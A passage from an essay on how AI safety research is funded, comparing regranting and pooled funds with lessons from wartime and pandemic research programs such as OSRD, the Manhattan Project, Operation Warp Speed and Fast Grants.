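All these systems are still small compared with the largest funders. SFF, Lightcone Commons, AISTOF, BlueDot and Manifund together expect to give roughly $168 million in 2026, about 9 percent of the total on Manifund's list. Regranting in particular would be hard to scale to the whole field. At the 2025 program's average of $14,000 a grant, spending Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would take more than 70,000 grants.

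Funding a single $100 million project would also take 500 regrantors, each committing an entire $200,000 budget. They would have to agree on one plan, and would lose most of their speed by doing so. Lightcone Commons can split the cost of large projects more easily, but its whole first round would cover less than half of the $100 million.

The systems also depend on many of the same people. SFF and Lightcone Commons share evaluators such as thezvi and two of their biggest donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz. Three Manifund regrantors were the first reviewers for a separate $1 million round that opened in the summer of 2026. Manifund says that several of its 2025 regrantors had earlier received Manifund grants. Manifund's regrantors also gave Lightcone Infrastructure $135,000 in the 2025 program. Because of this overlap, an applicant whom these people dislike has fewer real alternatives than there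 are funds. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, though, and people who have run projects may be better at judging them.

The donors may also share a financial risk. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. He asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent and thought it might be higher. If one crash would ruin both donors, having two of them does little to protect the field. Another commenter replied that AI safety might need the money less after such a crash, because AI progress would probably have slowed.

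More funders can also mean more work for applicants. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs a grant program for many causes. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the program received 654 applications and funded 42. If each application took five hours, applicants spent nearly 80 hours for every grant awarded. Alexander turned down some good ideas because he couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, so adding small programs doesn't guarantee that each application gets a proper review.

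Shared applications reduce this burden. Lightcone Commons imports proposals from Manifund and other programs, and its evaluators can recommend groups that never applied. Applications to the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enter the next Lightcone Commons round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. The first application for Astralis Foundation's middle powers program takes under an hour, and the foundation promises a first reply within four weeks.

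### Small grants from many funders, large grants from a few

Some people propose combining funders in layers, since individuals are good at small, quick grants and large funders can pay for big projects. Many donors and regrantors would make small exploratory grants, and specialists would manage modest budgets in areas they know well. Larger funders would then support the projects that did well, releasing more money as they reached agreed milestones. Prizes could pay for specific results, such as a test of a dangerous capability. Funders at every level would publish their reasons and review old grants so others could learn from them.

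Proponents prefer this to one giant fund, whose mistakes would affect everything. They also prefer it to having every donor make grants separately, which would leave founders spending their time rewriting applications.

Such a system would spread out most of the decisions but not most of the money. If a field with $1 billion a year gave $50 million of it through grants of $14,000, it would make about 3,600 small grants, but a few large funders would still control the other 95 percent. Small funders would mainly influence which projects the large funders saw. That influence could range from almost nothing to large, depending on how seriously the large funders took the small funders' choices.

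Timaeus went through roughly these layers of funding, and about three years passed between its first grant and its merger into Resolution. A team that starts the same way today would be too late if transformative AI were two years away. Large funders could speed up the process by investigating a project as soon as a trusted regrantor backs it. They could also skip the early layers for people with strong records, as Coefficient Giving did with Tsimerman's institute. For most newcomers on a two-year horizon, though, the first small grant would have to be useful by itself.

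## What do wartime and pandemic research programs show?

During the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and private donors paid for research that had to produce results within months or a few years. The best-known programs had strong central leadership, but their leaders usually funded several approaches at once, and some successful projects got their first money from other funders.

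### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

On June 12, 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush asked President Roosevelt to set up a committee of scientists to develop weapons. The committee was formally established 15 days later. In 1941 Roosevelt made it part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush in charge. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) reconstruct how OSRD worked, using its contract records and accounts by people who ran it. They warn that some of those people had their own policy agendas.

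Bush made the final decision on projects, but most of the good ideas came from people below him. Specialists drew up weapons projects with military officers, and a committee voted on them every week. For medical research, laboratories sent in proposals, and more than thirty committees of outside researchers reviewed them. A project could pass review within a week, and Bush could approve urgent requests immediately. Contractors almost always started work weeks or months before they signed a contract. The first contract might cover only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend it if the work went well.

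OSRD's budget grew from $6.2 million in its first fiscal year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. These increases, more than sixfold and then more than threefold, were well above the doubling that one advocate of more AI safety funders considers the limit for a large grantmaker. But OSRD started very small, and scientists were eager to help. By October 1941, its research involved 78 percent of America's top physicists.

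OSRD spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23 percent of the money, and ten universities together received 61.5 percent. OSRD chose contractors that already had the staff and equipment because it valued speed more than distributing the money widely.

The number of approaches OSRD funded depended on the problem. It concentrated radar research in one MIT laboratory, which grew to nearly 4,000 people. OSRD's leaders decided that dividing the work among several universities, as someone had suggested, would make it less efficient. For malaria, by contrast, OSRD supported work at many institutions, which tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. The army ended up using atabrine, an existing drug. The search produced chloroquine, which arrived too late for the war but became a very important treatment afterwards.

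OSRD supported two ways of making penicillin, growing it from mold and synthesizing it. Synthesis failed during the war, while monthly production from mold rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945, or from enough for about 425 patients to enough for about 650,000. But the work on synthesis may have slowed production from mold, because companies reportedly hesitated to build plants that a synthetic version might make worthless. Simple models of parallel attempts leave out the possibility that one attempt discourages another.

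A short horizon also changed what OSRD funded. Bush gave the atomic bomb priority over advanced rockets because he thought it more likely to be ready during the war. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. OSRD therefore mostly paid for applied work, with exceptions such as nuclear fission, where the possible benefit was enormous.

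The government closed OSRD after the war. Bush wanted a single new agency for basic research, but while Congress debated the idea for five years, the military, the National Institutes of Health and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over different parts of the field. So a country can return to having several funders after an emergency. This was easier for the US government than it would be for AI safety donors, because the government could give OSRD's work to other public agencies, some of which already existed.

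### Several routes to an atomic bomb

OSRD ran the early research on the atomic bomb, then handed it to the Army's Manhattan Project in May 1943. A bomb needed either plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is hard to separate from the common form, and nobody knew how to make enough of either. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* and its companion pages describe how the choices narrowed. In May 1942 a review found that no method was clearly ahead and recommended pursuing four as fast as possible. Three of these separated uranium, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor that could use either graphite or heavy water.

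In November the project's leaders canceled one of the separation methods, the centrifuge. They decided to build the other three at full scale without first testing them in pilot plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who led the project, then asked a small committee to check the plans. It preferred gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through fine barriers, and doubted that electromagnetic separation could produce enough uranium-235 to matter. Conant thought the electromagnetic method was the only one that might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944, and he won a compromise, a medium-sized plant. The Y-12 National Security Complex, on the site of that plant, describes the method as "reluctantly included at Conant's insistence." Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion on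 it.

The leaders left out another method, thermal diffusion, which separates uranium by heating one side of a column and cooling the other. Bush had considered and rejected it in 1942, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. But the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it with Navy funding, independently of the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1944, the barriers for gaseous diffusion weren't working well enough. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb, suggested using Abelson's method, and Groves had a plant built. It began enriching uranium 69 days after construction started, according to the National Park Service, though at a high cost and with more accidents than the other plants.

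| Method | Decision in 1942 | Contribution to the first bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | The review committee's first choice | Second stage of uranium enrichment |
| Electromagnetic separation | The committee had doubts, but Conant won a medium-sized plant | Final stage of enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion | Bush turned it down, but the Navy kept paying for it | First stage of enrichment |
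| Centrifuge | Leaders canceled it | None |
| Graphite reactor | Leaders approved it at full scale | Plutonium |
| Heavy-water reactor | Roosevelt approved heavy-water production | None |

Two of the three methods that enriched uranium for the first bomb would have had little or no support if the experts' first judgment had been final. Conant could save one by arguing for it from inside the program. The other survived because the Navy had its own money and didn't need Bush's consent.

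This is good evidence for having a second funder, but the Navy's role was limited. According to the Department of Energy, Bush knew about Abelson's work and encouraged the Navy in January 1943 to support it more. Thermal diffusion sped up a project that might have succeeded without it. The Navy kept the research going, but the central program had the resources to use it. Groves could build the plant so quickly partly because he controlled an almost finished power station nearby that could supply the steam.

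The project's deadline also turned out to be wrong. Its leaders were racing against Germany, which surrendered more than two months before the first test on July 16, 1945. By then the program was so far along that it continued anyway.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Officials from the health and defense departments chose which companies to support. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that they deliberately varied their choices, backing two vaccine candidates on each of three "platforms," or ways of teaching the immune system to recognize the virus. One platform was already used in vaccines such as the one for hepatitis B, but no vaccine licensed in the United States had used the other two.

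Regulators authorized two of the six vaccine candidates for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus. Both used messenger RNA (mRNA), one of the newer platforms, and each was about 95 percent effective in its trial. At the end of January 2021, one of the two candidates on the established platform was still in its final trials and the other had not begun them. If the officials had supported only the established platform, they would have had no authorized vaccine at that point.

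It mattered that they diversified across platforms and not just companies. Suppose each platform has a 50 percent chance of working against a new virus, and each candidate on a working platform has a 60 percent chance of success. Six candidates on one platform then have just under a 50 percent chance of producing at least one vaccine, while two candidates on each of three platforms have an 80 percent chance.

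The program also spent money to save time. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, knowing they might have to throw the doses away. They combined or overlapped some stages of testing, but still tried each vaccine on a small group before large trials. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion, roughly seven times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

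Even so, the program missed its production target. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but the companies had released only 63.7 million by January 31. According to GAO, factories, supplies and trained workers were all scarce. To help, the government used legal powers that a foundation doesn't have to give vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts.

Operation Warp Speed also chose among candidates that it had not created. a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay by the founders of a pandemic grant program, points out that Moderna, BioNTech and Novavax all began as startups with private backers willing to take risks. Both mRNA vaccines also used a stabilized version of a viral protein that came from research the National Institutes of Health had funded before 2020. Many separate funders had spent years developing the options before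 one program quickly selected from them. A field would gain less from centralizing before it has good options.

Gross and Sampat think the wider American response needed more central direction. The government concentrated on vaccines, while many other problems, such as how hospitals should manage patients, got less attention. An agency like OSRD could have looked for these gaps and kept researchers from all pursuing the same approach. But they acknowledge that research capacity is far more dispersed now than in 1940, which may be why the response was dispersed too.

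### One big trial and many small ones

Coordination helped most clearly in the search for COVID-19 treatments. In March 2020, researchers at Oxford began RECOVERY, a publicly funded trial that compared several treatments in hospitals across Britain. By June, they had found in a comparison of about 6,400 patients that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those who needed only oxygen.

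Most trials elsewhere were far smaller. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* covers 251 trials, which had a median of 101 patients, and a quarter of them had 56 or fewer. Most compared two groups of patients, so they couldn't test several drugs against a shared control group as RECOVERY did.

A trial of that size can detect only a very large effect. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 26 to 23 percent, which is about what dexamethasone did across all patients in RECOVERY. A trial with 50 patients in each group has about a 5 percent chance of finding a statistically clear benefit. Raising that chance to 80 percent requires about 6,400 patients in total.

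Now suppose researchers divide those 6,400 patients among 64 trials. If the drug works, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one trial finds a clear benefit. But if the drug does nothing, there is still an 80 percent chance that at least one trial appears to find one, because each trial has a small chance of a false positive. A doctor who hears about a single promising result therefore learns very little. Researchers can combine the results afterwards, but only if the trials measured the same things in compatible ways.

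The small trials failed because they divided the evidence among them. Testing different treatments wasn't the problem, since RECOVERY did that too. Separate funders could have avoided this by paying for parts of one shared trial, but each was free to start its own, and often nobody made them coordinate. AI safety funders could make the same mistake with experiments that need a lot of computing power or access to the largest models, each paying for a version too small to answer the question.

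### Fast Grants and the government agencies

In early April 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, started Fast Grants because scientists couldn't get money for COVID-19 research quickly. They took the idea partly from OSRD's predecessor, and Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* quotes Bush on how soon a wartime project could start. They launched the program about ten days after having the idea. Over the year they raised more than $50 million, from donors including Jack Dorsey, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, according to Fortune (2023), and made more than 260 grants.

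The application took less than half an hour to fill out. Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists, read more than 6,000 applications. At least three reviewers looked at every funded project, but they didn't have to agree, since the aim was to find projects that one or two of them strongly favored. The first grants went out within 48 hours. Later ones took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to look at earlier results.

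Each reviewer worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. That comes to between four and eight minutes of reviewing time per application, far less than the nearly two hours available in SFF's main 2026 round. The founders doubt that more time would have changed many decisions. They may be right, because they accepted only scientists who already ran their own research programs and were working on COVID-19, so the reviewers could rely on applicants' track records. Someone starting a new AI safety organization may have no such record.

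When the founders later surveyed recipients, 64 percent said their work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32 percent said it had sped their work up by a few months. But the respondents had received money and might want more, and the survey had no comparison group. A better test would follow scientists who narrowly missed a grant and see how many found money elsewhere, and how soon. The founders think it quite possible that most recipients would eventually have found other funding.

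The organizers of Fast Grants believe it sped up some important work by perhaps six months but had no effect on when vaccines arrived. One of the better results was a saliva test developed at Yale, which helped when nasal swabs were scarce.

Fast funding didn't remove other delays. The founders paid for several American trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, usually because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. More than a year into the pandemic, Americans had completed trials of only ten drugs for COVID-19. AI safety projects can face similar delays after a grant arrives, for instance in hiring or in getting access to a company's models, and adding funders wouldn't shorten those delays.

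Fast Grants had many donors but a single process for choosing grants. It became another funder without consulting the existing ones, and it was useful mostly because they were slow. The NIH, the largest American funder of medical research, usually takes 200 to 600 days to make a decision.

But a large public agency can move quickly. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the science policy think tank IFP, compares the NIH with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which has about a fifth of the NIH's budget. The NSF's pandemic grants peaked in May 2020 and the NIH's in September. Over the year the NSF made more than 800 such grants, worth $140 million. Nearly all came from programs that let its staff approve grants without outside reviewers. These programs usually pay within a month, but their grants are capped at two or three hundred thousand dollars.

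Congress requires the NIH to use outside reviewers for most grants, and IFP considers this a major reason for the difference. It can't be the whole explanation, because one NIH program to expand COVID-19 test production used outside reviewers and still funded successful applicants in 35 days on average. Its reviewers worked full weeks for little or no pay, and its applicants were few and had similar goals.

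The NIH and the NSF are both large central funders, so their different speeds came from their rules and staffing rather than from how centralized they were. Having two agencies still helped, because scientists who were waiting for the NIH in May could apply to the NSF. However, the NIH gave out about ten times as much pandemic money over the year.

IFP also argues that in a crisis, a funder's biggest successes matter most, so the funder should worry less about approving some weak projects. That is reasonable when a weak project only wastes money. IFP lists several good projects that the NSF funded quickly, but accepts that these examples don't prove the grants were as good on average as slower ones would have been.

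### Decentralized firms in the Great Recession

A few famous programs can't settle whether centralization helps in a crisis, but companies provide a much larger sample. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) tests two opposing ideas. In a crisis, local managers might matter more because conditions change quickly and they see the changes first, or headquarters might matter more because somebody has to make painful decisions.

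The researchers used surveys of firms in ten wealthy countries and of business sites in the United States to measure how much power headquarters had given local plant managers before the 2008–09 recession. They then compared how the firms did afterwards. In the industries the crisis hit hardest, decentralized firms did better than centralized ones. The result held up when the researchers checked other explanations, such as managers' fear of bankruptcy.

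An earlier version of the paper, *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization and Growth in Bad Times*, also estimates that differences in how firms were organized accounted for about 15 percent of the differences between countries in economic growth after the crisis. That is a substantial share for one feature of management. Although decentralization helped the average firm in bad times, Aghion and colleagues say it is the wrong choice in many environments.

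The study is observational, so firms that trusted their local managers may have differed in other ways that the researchers couldn't fully account for. It also examines delegation inside a company, where each plant manager had the same owner and budget as the rest of the firm. The closest equivalent in AI safety is a large funder that gives its grantmakers more freedom, as Coefficient Giving has been doing, rather than a group of separate foundations. Plant managers can also see from their sales whether a decision worked, which grantmakers usually can't.

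### What carries over to AI safety

Most of these programs had a clear target and a way to tell whether they had reached it. Engineers could weigh the uranium-235 that a plant produced, and researchers could count infections or deaths in a trial. AI safety funders disagree about both. Some want technical methods for aligning very capable systems, while others want to slow AI development or prepare governments for it. No existing test could establish in advance that a superintelligent system will be safe.

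Without such a test, a central funder loses much of its advantage in running several approaches. OSRD could start with five ways of making bomb material and drop those that fell behind, but an AI safety funder that starts with five approaches may have to drop some because its staff find them unconvincing. Groves's review committee judged electromagnetic separation this way and was partly wrong, even though its members were experts and the physics was well understood.

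Some AI safety work is closer to the wartime model. Protecting AI models from theft has a fairly clear goal, and a funder can pay skilled attackers to test the defenses. Technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI could also be built to a specification. One funder could set requirements for such projects, pay several teams and compare their results. This would be much harder for research on whether advanced models have hidden goals, because people don't yet agree on what would count as a successful answer.

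Wartime leaders also had powers and money that no private funder has. OSRD had an almost unlimited budget, and Bush could go directly to the president when agencies quarreled. Despite its central position, OSRD faced competition for scientists and materials, and its own divisions had disputes. In an earlier paper, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, Gross and Sampat treat the choice between concentrated and distributed funding as a tradeoff that depends on the problem, even in a crisis.

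Finally, people remember these programs because they succeeded. Suppose governments run 100 crash programs and 10 succeed. If people remember 9 of the 10 successes but only 9 of the 90 failures, half of the programs they remember will be successes, although the true rate is 10 percent. Some efforts modeled on the Manhattan Project were less successful, including the American War on Cancer, which began in the 1970s and did not end the disease.

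The same bias affects stories about independent funders. People retell the Navy's thermal diffusion work because the Manhattan Project ended up needing it, and have mostly forgotten the side projects that led nowhere. Comparisons such as the one between the NSF and the NIH are less prone to this bias, because both agencies would have been compared however well they did.
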